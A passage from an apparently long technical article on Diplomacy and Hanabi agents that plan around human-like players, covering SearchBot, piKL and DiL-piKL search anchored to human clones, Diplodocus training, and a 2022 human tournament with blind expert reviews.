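Hu and colleagues' best response scored 23.19 points with the Hanabi clone, which scores 19.72 with a copy of itself. The gain alone doesn't prove that the agent exploited the clone, because a better partner can also raise a team's score by making fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues suspect that it did, because the score is very high for such a weak partner. They also trained an agent with a stronger model of people. That model scored 21.8 to 22.7 with itself, but the pair scored about the same as the first pair, 23.0 to 23.3. The best response to the clone scored lower when they paired it with real people.

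Overcooked provides a more extreme example. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested agents that calculated a nearly optimal plan from the partner's exact behavior instead of learning a policy. They made the clones always take their most likely action to keep the calculation manageable. An agent that planned for the human proxy did well with it. An agent that planned for the first clone did much worse with the proxy, because the agent and the proxy often got stuck in a loop until the game ended. Both clones had learned from the same kind of games in the same kitchens, but the plan failed as soon as the partner did something slightly different.

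In no-press Diplomacy, the corresponding agent is BRBot, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained as an approximate best response to six copies of a model that imitates human play. In 50 games against people, its average score was 23% (standard error four points), while the self-play agent DORA averaged 13%. Training against imitated human play therefore helped a great deal. But against a varied pool of agents, BRBot scored 18%, while Diplodocus scored 28% to 29%.

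Three expert players reviewed some of BRBot's games without knowing which agent was playing. Their opinions of its strength differed, but they all criticized its cooperation. One described it as "hyperactively trying to coordinate" with every other power at once, which doesn't signal to any particular power that it wants an alliance. Playing Turkey in one game, it supported another power's convoy from Greece to Smyrna, one of its own home centers. Another expert found that its "nonsensical supports" were much more common than useful ones.

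Clones also blunder more than good players do, so an agent that trains only against clones can learn to expect blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues note that this distorts the value function in positions that require accurate play, such as a stalemate line, a defensive position that holds only as long as the defenders keep giving the right orders. The agent may expect to break through a line that competent people would hold. One of the experts thought BRBot did best when its neighbors made severe mistakes.

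### What a planner needs from the clone

A clone can be useful for planning even if it plays poorly. In the pool where Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy clone scored 7.9%, the agent RMBot scored 31.3%. RMBot used the same clone to list up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player, then searched one turn ahead to choose among them. The orders the clone rated most likely were often not the best, but the list evidently included much better ones.

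A planner needs the clone to rank the actions people might plausibly take. The value function can estimate which of them lead to a good score, as long as the list includes the strong human moves. If the clone's input includes messages as well as the board, it can also learn misleading links between what players write and what they do, which makes its ranking less reliable.

The ranking also covers the agent's own moves. Best-response training uses the clone only to simulate the other players, and the objective doesn't discourage moves that no person would make. A clone trained on human games would presumably give a very low probability to Turkey helping another power's army into Smyrna.

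## Search that stays close to human play

SearchBot, presented in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), was the first agent to play no-press Diplomacy clearly at a human level. It reached that level by adding one turn of search to a model trained to imitate human players. Gray and colleagues trained the model on webDiplomacy games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. Unlike DipNet's training data, theirs included players who went on to do badly in the game, because a planner also has to predict opponents who are losing.

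On each turn, SearchBot uses the clone to list candidate sets of orders for each of the seven powers, usually five per unit, so a power with four units gets 20 candidates. Each combination of candidates, one per power, leads to a new board. From there the clone plays two or three more rounds of moves for every power, and a value network estimates each power's final score.

The search then has to work out how likely each power is to choose each candidate. It can't do this one power at a time, because France's best orders depend on Germany's and vice versa. It can't try every combination either, because 30 candidates for each of the seven powers would make about 22 billion combinations.

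### Regret minimization and Hedge

SearchBot gets around this with regret matching, which DORA also uses. The procedure simulates the same turn hundreds or thousands of times. In each round, every power draws one of its candidates at random from its current policy. For each power, the program then scores all of that power's candidates against the orders the other six drew. With 30 candidates per power, the program evaluates at most 210 boards per round.

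A candidate's *regret* is how much more a power would have scored in total if it had chosen that candidate in every round so far, instead of the ones it actually chose. Suppose France has averaged a score of 0.11 (11% of the total) over ten rounds. Against the same orders from the other powers, candidate A would have averaged 0.10, B 0.14 and C 0.12. The regrets are −0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. Regret matching chooses candidates with probability proportional to their positive regrets, so in the next round France would choose B with probability 75% and C with probability 25%, and would not choose A.

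Hedge is another rule for the same job. Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced it in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. In round *t*, it sets the probability of each action *a* to

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}}\right)$$

where $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average score that *a* would have earned in the rounds so far. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 100%. The temperature κ controls how sharply the policy favors the better candidates. At κ = 0.02, France would choose B 67% of the time, C 24% and A 9%. The temperature falls as the rounds go by, and at κ = 0.01 France would choose B 87% of the time.

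Both rules are forms of regret minimization, so a player who follows either one ends up with an average regret per round close to zero, whatever the other players do. In two-player zero-sum games, this makes average policies approach an equilibrium. In a seven-player game, play is guaranteed only to approach a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. Because the players' choices in such an equilibrium can depend on one another, an agent that plays only its own part has no guarantee of doing well.

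Gray and colleagues tested whether separate runs of the search reach incompatible equilibria, as DORA's training runs did. The average of the policies from separate runs was about as close to an equilibrium as the policies from a single run. The runs shared candidates and a value network, both learned from human games, which probably helped make their policies compatible.

### Where SearchBot departs from human play

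Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), and it ranked 17th among the site's 901 no-press players. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of play, so these figures cover more than one version of the agent.

Most of SearchBot's strength came from the search. A single SearchBot among six copies of its own clone scored 52.7%. Two of the world's best players also looked for weaknesses by playing 35 games against six copies of each agent, and averaged 22.5% against the clone but 5.7% against SearchBot.

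The clone's probabilities determine which orders become candidates, but regret matching and Hedge don't use them after that. An order that one person in a hundred would choose is then treated the same as one that most people would choose. Gray and colleagues published one run of the search for the opening turn that shows the effect. In the clone's favorite opening for Turkey, the army in Smyrna moves to Constantinople. The clone gives this opening a probability of 62%, but SearchBot's search gave it 3%. The search put 83% on an opening that differs only in sending that army to Armenia, on the Russian border. The estimated scores were 12.8% for the usual opening and 13.8% for the other. This one-point gap may be smaller than the error in the estimates, but it was enough for the search to favor the Armenia opening over the usual human choice. A Russian player would probably see the move to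 Armenia as a threat.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed some of SearchBot's games. He rated one game as Germany nine out of ten and one as Italy three out of ten, calling an early attack on Vienna in the Italian game "just wrong against human players". Gray and colleagues also saw SearchBot keep attacking its natural allies when only cooperation could stop another power from winning. In some of these positions, none of the candidate actions could have prevented the loss, so better rules for choosing among them can't fix the problem.

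### Measuring distance from the human policy

To keep the search near human play, a designer needs a measure of how far one policy is from another. Jacob and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and an anchor policy τ, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

with natural logarithms. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

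Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A policy that always chooses A has a divergence from human play of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while one that always chooses B has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. If people never chose B, any policy that sometimes chose it would have infinite divergence.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. In the order used here, a policy is penalized heavily for choosing actions that people rarely choose, but only slightly for leaving out some of the things people do. This suits an agent whose partners have to make sense of its moves, and lets it drop a common human blunder with almost no penalty.

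### The piKL objective

In piKL, each player *i* tries to maximize

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies. The second is the penalty for leaving the anchor policy, weighted by the anchor strength λ.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, each action has a fixed value *Q(a)*, and the best policy is

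$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the objective. So Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives the formula.

If the same two actions, A and B, are worth 0.10 and 0.14 respectively, the agent multiplies the human odds of one to nine for B by exp(0.04/λ). The table gives each resulting policy with its average score, its penalty and the difference between the two.

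| Anchor strength λ | Probability of B | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.106 | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 86% | 0.134 | 0.016 | 0.118 |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.140 | 0.002 | 0.138 |

At λ = 0.1, always choosing B would incur a penalty of 0.23 for a gain of 0.04, so the agent stays close to the human policy. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, less than the gain. The agent is equally likely to choose either action when λ is about 0.018.

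These values of λ suit Diplomacy, where a player's score lies between 0 and 1. Hanabi scores go up to 25, so the Hanabi version of piKL uses larger values.

### One round of the search

In practice the values don't stay fixed, because the other players' policies change too. Jacob and colleagues therefore built the penalty into Hedge and called the result piKL-Hedge. Their Diplomacy agent considers up to 30 candidates for each power. It skips SearchBot's extra rounds of moves, since the researchers had trained the value network to predict the estimates that those extra rounds would produce. One round of the search goes as follows:

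1. The program computes a policy for each of the seven powers from the power's average scores so far and the clone's probabilities:

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

2. It draws one set of orders for each power from these policies.
3. For each power, it combines every candidate in turn with the orders it drew for the other six, applies the rules of the game, and has the value network estimate the score on the resulting board.
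4. It adds these estimates to the running averages *Q*, lowers the temperature κ and starts the next round.

After 512 rounds, the agent draws its real orders from the average of all the policies it computed for its own power.

With λ = 0, the formula in step 1 is ordinary Hedge. With a very large λ, it gives the clone's probabilities. For values in between, the policy approaches one proportional to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) as the temperature κ falls toward zero. In the example with actions A and B, the agent chooses B 71% of the time when λ and κ are both 0.01, and this rises toward 86% as κ shrinks.

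piKL applies the penalty to all seven powers, so it also changes how the agent predicts its opponents will play. SearchBot's search ends up predicting opponents who choose whatever scores best on the value network's estimates. A model trained only to imitate humans would predict opponents who repeat common human moves without considering the consequences. piKL predicts opponents who look for good orders but give up a common human move for a rare one only if the gain is large enough.

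Gray and colleagues had already compared the two extremes, SearchBot and an agent that chose its best candidate assuming everyone else would follow the clone. Against six clones, where this assumption was correct, the agent scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But the agent scored only 11.1% against six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot scored 17.2% against six copies of the other agent. Human opponents presumably fall between a clone and a SearchBot.

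### What the theorems cover

Jacob and colleagues proved that, in any game, piKL-Hedge's average regret per round goes to zero whatever the other players do, with the penalty counted as part of the score. From this they derived two results about the average policy.

The distance bound holds for any number of players. After many rounds, the KL divergence between a player's average policy and the anchor is at most *D*/λ, where *D* is an upper limit on the possible scores, so the bound tightens as λ grows. But it is very loose at the settings the researchers used. In Diplomacy *D* is 1, which gives a bound of 10 at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. A policy that always chose an action with an anchor probability of 1% would have a divergence of only 4.6. The theorem confirms the direction of the effect, but only experiments can show that the agent stays close to human play.

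The equilibrium result covers only two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, where neither player can gain more than λβ by switching to another policy. β is log(1/τ), where τ is the anchor's probability for its least likely action. If that probability is 1%, β is 4.6, so a player could gain at most 0.0046 at λ = 0.001 and at most 0.46 at λ = 0.1. Staying closer to human habits can therefore make an agent easier to exploit. Jacob and colleagues showed this in Colonel Blotto, a small game in which two players divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. Raising λ moved the policy toward the anchor and made it more exploitable.

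Bakhtin and colleagues later strengthened these results in the Diplodocus paper. They removed a restriction on how fast the algorithm learns and proved that in two-player zero-sum games the players' current policies, not just their averages, converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with penalties.

piKL's theoretical guarantees don't show that it will do well with people in seven-player Diplomacy. The equilibrium theorems don't apply to seven players. The regret guarantee does, but it covers only a single simulated turn with a limited list of candidate actions and scores from a value network, so it can't correct a missing candidate or a wrong estimate. It also doesn't depend on how people behave, so it can't show that the simulated opponents resemble real ones. That resemblance depends on the policy cloned from human play and on the choice of λ.

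### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists had a related model of human behavior long before piKL. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proposed it in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In an ordinary equilibrium, players never choose an action that scores even slightly worse than another. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make errors, but they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. Each player also takes into account that the others err in the same way. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments. In the standard version, the probabilities are

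$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the piKL formula without τ. Jacob and colleagues point out that piKL-Hedge converges toward a quantal response equilibrium when the anchor gives every action the same probability. In this reading, λ measures how prone the players are to error. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as the errors shrink to zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

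A human anchor changes which errors the model predicts. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.01, players without an anchor would choose B 98% of the time because it scores 0.04 more. With the anchor, they would choose it 86% of the time because 90% of people choose A. The anchor matters most when two actions have similar values. In the left-or-right game, both sides score the same against a partner who is equally likely to go either way. A quantal response model predicts that players will choose each side equally often, while piKL predicts the side that people usually take.

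### Predicting human orders in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues tested how well different agents predict human play on 226 no-press games held out from training. They measured each agent's *top-1 accuracy*, the share of units for which the order the agent rated most likely was the one the person gave. Clones of this kind match well over half of the orders. Gray and colleagues' clone, for example, reached 62.9% on a different set of test games.

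DORA, which learned without human games, matched only 29.1% of human orders. The version that started from human-trained networks and kept drawing its candidates from the human policy matched 37.8%. These agents misjudge many human orders, which helps explain why they plan badly around human-like players.

With λ = 0.1, the piKL agent predicted the orders of both weak and strong human players about as accurately as the clone did. It also matched the clone in how much probability it gave to the orders people chose, so the agreement was not limited to the most likely order.

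Unregularized search was less accurate. The piKL agent with λ = 0.001 beat both Hedge and regret matching by about 6% on this measure.

### How well the agents scored

Jacob and colleagues measured playing strength by putting a single copy of each agent among six clones, where a seventh clone would average 14.3%. They also used the mixed pool of eight agents described earlier, which always included RMBot. RMBot used the same networks as the piKL agent but searched with regret matching and no penalty. Because they ran a separate pool for each setting of λ, the fairest comparison for the piKL agent's score is RMBot's score in the same pool.

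| Agent | Among six clones | In a mixed pool | RMBot in the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% | 36.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% |

Jacob and colleagues report that, at λ = 0.1, the agent improved on the clone's score by a factor of 1.4 and predicted human play just as accurately. But it was still much weaker than the agents that searched more freely, and RMBot scored more than twice as much in the mixed pool.

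Among the clones, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored about six points higher than both unregularized search agents, Hedge and RMBot (RMBot scored 46.2%). The standard error of each score is 1.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the mixed pool, the agent led RMBot by only 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.7. This is weak evidence, particularly since this setting was the best of several.

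The test among six clones also gives piKL an advantage, because piKL uses the clone as the anchor for every simulated opponent and so its assumptions about the other players are unusually accurate. The mixed pool is a harder test because it includes agents that search. Both tests use only programs, so neither measures how well the agent would cooperate with people.

The piKL agent scored 16.6% among six SearchBots, and 20.3% when it used the same search settings as they did. This comparison is less informative about the penalty because the agent also had better policy and value networks, which would have helped even without an anchor.

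### A check in chess and Go

Chess and Go have much larger game records, so they allow a cleaner test of whether search near a human policy predicts people better. Monte Carlo tree search, the usual search method for these games, already behaves much like piKL because it explores moves that a policy network rates as likely, and one setting controls how strongly it favors them. Jacob and colleagues used human clones as the policy network. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, a well-chosen setting raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the agent won 88% of its games against the clone, counting a draw as half a win. For professional Go games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, with a win rate of 87.6%. Searching with too little weight on the human policy made predictions worse than the clone's. The gains in chess were generally larger for stronger players and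 for games with more thinking time, which fits the idea that search captures some of the calculation that clones miss. In Diplomacy, piKL never clearly predicted people better than the clone did. One turn of search may be too shallow to capture how Diplomacy players plan, or the value network may be too inaccurate.

### One anchor strength for two jobs

The Diplomacy results make λ hard to choose, because piKL uses the same value for the agent's own orders and for its model of the other players. A λ of 0.1 predicted people as well as the clone did, but a λ of 0.001 scored best. At 0.001, an advantage of one point multiplies the odds of an action by about 22,000. An agent with this setting plays strongly, but it also predicts that its six opponents will abandon common human moves for tiny gains. Diplodocus addresses this by using a distribution over λ instead of a single value.

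## Planning for a mixture of human-like players

Diplodocus uses distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), an extension of piKL. DiL-piKL gives the simulated players a range of anchor strengths (λ), and the agent then chooses its real orders with a low λ.

### A new anchor strength in every round

In each round of search in DiL-piKL, each player first draws a λ at random from a distribution β, then applies the piKL formula with that value. The rest of the round works as in piKL.

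Diplodocus normally draws from four values, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with equal probability. In the earlier example, where people prefer action A but action B scores more, a player would choose B almost always at the two lowest values, 86% of the time at 0.01 and 14% of the time at 0.1. Averaging over the four values, the search predicts a 75% chance that the player chooses B.

In the Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest thinking of each λ as a type of player. A player with λ at 0.1 follows human habits closely, while a player with λ at 0.0001 chooses almost entirely by score. The agent is given how common each type is, but it doesn't infer which type it is facing. Apart from a special setting for the first turn, it uses the same distribution over four λ values for every opponent throughout the game, however well or badly that opponent has played. The anchor network can still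 react to recent orders, which are part of its input.

The mixture also changes how often simulated players make bad mistakes during search. The table shows how often a simulated player picks the lower-scoring of two actions that people choose equally often. A point is 1% of the total score.

| Anchor strength | Worse action costs 1 point | Worse action costs 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 27% | 0.005% |
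| λ = 0.1 | 48% | 27% |
| Mixture of four values | 19% | 7% |

A player makes the ten-point mistake about once in 22,000 turns when λ is 0.01, which is surely too rare for people, and more than a quarter of the time when λ is 0.1. Under the mixture, large mistakes are uncommon but still possible. Bakhtin and colleagues describe this as a distribution with fatter tails and suggest that it may work better across different playing styles and situations.

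### Playing a low λ against the mixture

An agent that knows roughly how its opponents play should choose something close to a best response, because drawing its own orders from the mixture would copy human mistakes along with human habits. DiL-piKL therefore has one setting for the anchor strengths of the simulated players and another for the anchor strength used to choose the agent's real orders. Different combinations of these settings give most of the agents described so far.

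| λ of the simulated players | λ of the agent's real orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Human clone |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to the clone |
| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium search without an anchor |
| One middle value | The same value | piKL |
| A mixture | Low | Diplodocus |

During the search, the agent's own power also draws its λ from the mixture. If Diplodocus plays France, the simulated Germany prepares for the moves a human-like France would make rather than the moves Diplodocus will choose. This is realistic, since human opponents don't know how strongly the agent will optimize. The search produces an average score for each of France's candidate moves. These averages don't depend on France's λ in any one round, so the program can use them to compute a policy for any λ.

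Bakhtin and colleagues' theorems about piKL also apply to this setup, with the same limits as before. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies now converge to an equilibrium in which neither player knows the other's λ.

### Settings during play

Diplodocus chooses its real orders with λ at 0.0001, which makes the penalty tiny. If 99 people in 100 would choose one action and the other person would choose a second, the second needs to score only about 0.05 points more for the agent to rate them equally. Whatever makes Diplodocus compatible with people must therefore come mostly from the orders its policy network proposes, the opponents it simulates, and the value network's predictions of how the game will continue.

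On the first turn only, the simulated players draw λ from 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 (rounded), and the agent plays with λ at 0.01. Bakhtin and colleagues chose these values to make the agent's openings more varied and closer to human openings.

SearchBot's opening as Turkey shows why this helps. The clone gave the usual opening a probability of 62%, but SearchBot mostly replaced it with a move to Armenia that its search valued one point higher. Suppose the clone gave the Armenia opening a probability of 10%. With λ at 0.01, a one-point advantage multiplies an action's odds by 2.7, so an agent choosing between these two openings would still pick the usual one about 70% of the time. With λ at 0.0001, it would open with Armenia in every game.

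### The training loop

Diplodocus became much stronger when Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL to train its policy and value networks as well as for search. They call this training method RL-DiL-piKL. With networks trained only on human games, DiL-piKL search did little or no better against other agents than plain Hedge.

The anchor is a clone trained on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, some with messages and some without. An input to the network marks whether a game has messages. The researchers used only moves by the top half of rated players and left out turns where a player missed the deadline and the website entered default orders.

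Like DORA, RL-DiL-piKL learns from self-play and runs a search on every turn. But its policy and value networks start as copies of the human-trained ones. Training then repeats these steps:

1. On each turn of a self-play game, the policy network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each power.
2. DiL-piKL searches over these candidates for 256 rounds, using the current value network and the human anchor.
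3. The program chooses the orders to play by drawing a λ from the distribution and sampling from the policy for that λ. About one time in ten, it picks a random candidate instead.
4. It saves the position along with the policies and scores that the search produced.
5. Separate training processes draw saved positions at random and update both networks, and the self-play games periodically switch to the new versions.

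The value network learns by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(V(s) - r(s) - \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V\big(f(s,a)\big)\right)^2$$

Here *s* is the current board, *a* is a combination of orders for all seven powers, σ(*a*) is the probability the search gives that combination, and *f(s,a)* is the board it leads to. *r(s)* is any score the players receive at this point, and γ is a discount on future scores. The update moves the value of a position toward the average value of the positions that could come next, weighted by their probability in the search, so what the network learns about final positions gradually spreads back to earlier ones.

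The policy network learns with the same cross-entropy loss as a human clone, but its target is the search's policy instead of a human move. The search uses a randomly chosen λ for each target, so the network learns to propose ordinary human orders as well as stronger, less common ones. Bakhtin and colleagues found that these proposals were varied enough for the search without DORA's double-oracle step.

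A later no-press agent also learns from this kind of search. *DipLLM* (2025) uses piKL-Hedge to score candidate orders, then fine-tunes a language model with eight billion parameters on the results.

The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with players whose λ was 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with players whose λ was 0.01 or 0.1. Both use the settings described above when they play, so the differences between them come from training.

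### Why the anchor stays fixed

The human anchor never changes during training. If the program replaced it with the latest policy after each round, the policy could drift far from human play through small steps. In the example with actions A and B, a player with λ at 0.1 chooses B 14% of the time. If that policy became the new anchor and training continued this way for ten rounds in all, the player would choose B 86% of the time, the same as with the original anchor and λ at 0.01. After a hundred rounds, the human preference for A would have almost no effect.

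Starting from human-trained networks doesn't prevent this drift. The DORA variant that drew its candidate orders from the human policy had no anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues report in the DORA paper that its score among six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. Another version, which also updated its candidate policy, scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. SearchBot plays in a fairly human-like way, so it seems that the longer these agents trained, the less their play suited games with human-like players.

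The Diplodocus researchers measured drift from human play directly during training. They checked how often each agent's policy network, without search, gave the highest probability to the order a person had chosen in about 630 games held out from the clone's training. They also played one copy of each agent against six copies of HedgeBot, an updated SearchBot that uses Hedge. DORA, which started from random networks, moved away from human play as it trained, and so did DNVI, which used DORA's method but started from human-trained networks. Diplodocus-High kept its accuracy at predicting human orders high while its score against the HedgeBots rose considerably. DORA and DNVI did far worse on both measures.

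This result partly follows from the design. The policy network learns to predict players with randomly chosen anchor strengths, and one of the two strengths for Diplodocus-High was 0.1, at which Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted people as well as a clone did. The finding that the score could keep rising under this constraint is more informative.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues kept the same human clone as the anchor throughout training, also to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the idea to driving. It trains a policy through 20 billion steps of self-play, with a KL penalty that pulls the policy toward a fixed clone of human drivers. The penalty uses the opposite order from piKL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, which penalizes a policy heavily for dropping something people do.

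### Valuing positions that people can hold

A search that looks one turn ahead relies on the value network to score the resulting positions, and those scores depend on how the players are expected to play from there. DORA's value network scores positions as if all seven players will keep playing like DORA, so it may rate a position highly because a neighbor is about to send help that no human would send. BRBot's value network, as noted earlier, bases its scores on play that includes a clone's blunders.

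Those blunders matter a lot when a player is defending a stalemate line. Suppose a defender with 15% of the score loses everything if the line breaks, and a clone playing that defender enters the wrong orders on 10% of turns. The clone would hold the line for ten turns only about 35% of the time. A network trained on such games would rate the defender's position as nearly lost.

In the piKL formula, the 15-point loss makes the mistake much less likely. With λ at 0.1, the player makes it on 2.4% of turns, and with λ at 0.01, almost never. If the two types are equally common, as in the training of Diplodocus-High, the line holds for ten turns about 89% of the time. The players still follow human habits wherever little is at stake. Bakhtin and colleagues partly credit this for Diplodocus's success, because its value network learns from players who are human-like but blunder less than a clone.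 They also credit the agent's playing a strong policy against a varied population, which should keep it from overfitting to a clone's quirks.

### Scores among other agents

The researchers first tested the agents in a pool of eight other programs. For each game, they drew all seven players at random from the pool plus the agent under test, and kept only games that included that agent. Each test used 1,000 games, and each score has a standard error of about one point.

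| Agent | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | RL-DiL-piKL, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 in training | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | RL-DiL-piKL, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 in training | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from human networks, with candidates from the human policy | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to the human clone | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from human networks | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Hedge search with human-trained networks | 14% |
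| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |
| FPPI-2 | Anthony and colleagues' self-play agent | 9% |
| SearchBot | Regret-matching search, original networks | 7% |
| SL | Anthony and colleagues' human clone | 6% |

BRBot is the most useful comparison because it trained the same way as Diplodocus except for the anchor strengths, which were zero for one player and close to infinite for the six clones. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two values, presumably by mistake.) Replacing the clones with a mixture of better players gained about ten points in this pool.

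The pool somewhat favors Diplodocus. Five of the eight programs search with DiL-piKL, and a sixth plays a one-turn best response to the clone, so most opponents resemble the players Diplodocus trained with. The bottom three agents in the table also used older networks than the rest, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### The 2022 tournament

In January 2022, the researchers tested four agents against people: BRBot, DORA and the two versions of Diplodocus. Each agent played 50 games, each against six people. The 62 participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and ranged from beginners to experts. Of these, 44 played more than two games and 39 played at least five.

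All players were anonymous during the games. The participants knew that every game included an AI agent, but not which power it controlled. If they had known, they might have ganged up on it because it was an easy target to agree on. The researchers paid participants by the hour rather than by results to reduce the temptation to collude.

Players had five minutes for each turn. To keep games to a few hours, the organizers ended them at a random point. At the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, there was a 20% chance that the game would stop, and from 1913 the chance was 40%. Players knew these odds, and the agents had trained under the same odds.

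This plan went wrong in the first 80 or so games, about 40% of the tournament. The contractor running the tournament ended them early, so more of them stopped between 1909 and 1911 than the rules allowed for. The researchers corrected the problem as soon as they found it, but they don't estimate its effect on the results. Early endings presumably helped whoever was ahead, but the agents had trained to expect longer games on average, so it isn't clear who benefited.

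The researchers used Elo ratings to rank the 43 participants, including the agents, who had played at least five games. A lead of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold advantage in expected score. The ratings account for the strength of a player's opponents and the countries the player drew. France was the best country and England the worst, with a gap of 102 Elo points, so a player could expect to score about 1.8 times as much playing France as playing England.

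| Elo rank | Player | Elo | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 7 | Human | 102 | 18% ± 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Human | 96 | 17% ± 3 | 51 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |
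| 43 | Human | −187 | 1% ± 1 | 7 |

The two Diplodocus agents had the highest average scores of all players with more than two games. Two people had higher averages, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in a single game.

An average player would score 14.3%, and both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above that, so they were clearly strong players in this field. They also clearly outperformed DORA. Other comparisons are much less certain. Diplodocus-High scored four points more than BRBot, but the standard error of that difference is almost six points. If the true gap is four points, detecting it at two standard errors would take roughly 400 games per agent. The two-point lead over the best-ranked human is even less certain, since that person played only 13 games.

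Bakhtin and colleagues write that the results do not conclusively show Diplodocus to be better than the best human players, and do not by themselves clearly separate it from BRBot. They conclude that Diplodocus plays at least at the level of the experts in this group. As evidence of a real advantage over BRBot, they note that both Diplodocus agents also beat it in the pool of programs, where the error margins were small. This is reasonable support, though that pool is biased toward Diplodocus.

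### What the experts saw

The players were anonymous, so they couldn't learn an agent's style over several games and decide whether to trust it, as people often do in Diplomacy. The researchers therefore asked three experts for the blind reviews mentioned earlier, which covered all four agents. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one as each power, with the agents' names and the dates hidden. No two experts saw the same games.

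| | Strongest | Most human-like | Best to cooperate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Expert 2 | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High |
| Expert 3 | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-Low |

All three chose a Diplodocus agent in every category and rated DORA as poor. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and didn't seem to account for players wanting revenge. Such mistakes are to be expected from DORA because it never trained with human-like players.

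The experts agreed much less about the two versions of Diplodocus. Expert 1 called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while Expert 2 called it "very weak" and thought it abandoned its position for risky adventures. Expert 1 also ranked BRBot slightly ahead of Diplodocus-High. There were only seven games per agent, and each expert saw different games, so some of the disagreement may come from which games they saw.

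The two agents also had different weaknesses as allies. Expert 3 praised the way Diplodocus-High signaled alliances, but found that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had turned it down, and often tried to ally with a player who was attacking it. Expert 1 thought it put little effort into cooperation and called it "practical" and "boring". Expert 1 liked cooperating with Diplodocus-Low best, but saw it reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes undid good work before it brought any benefit. This is probably because Diplodocus runs a new search each turn and its objective does not reward staying with an ally.

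Outside the study, one of the researchers behind Cicero reported in a comment on a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz that an expert player had called Diplodocus the best no-press player in existence, or at least one of the top five. This is weaker evidence than the blind reviews because it is one person's remark under a video, passed on by a member of the team.

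## How Cicero plans from conversation

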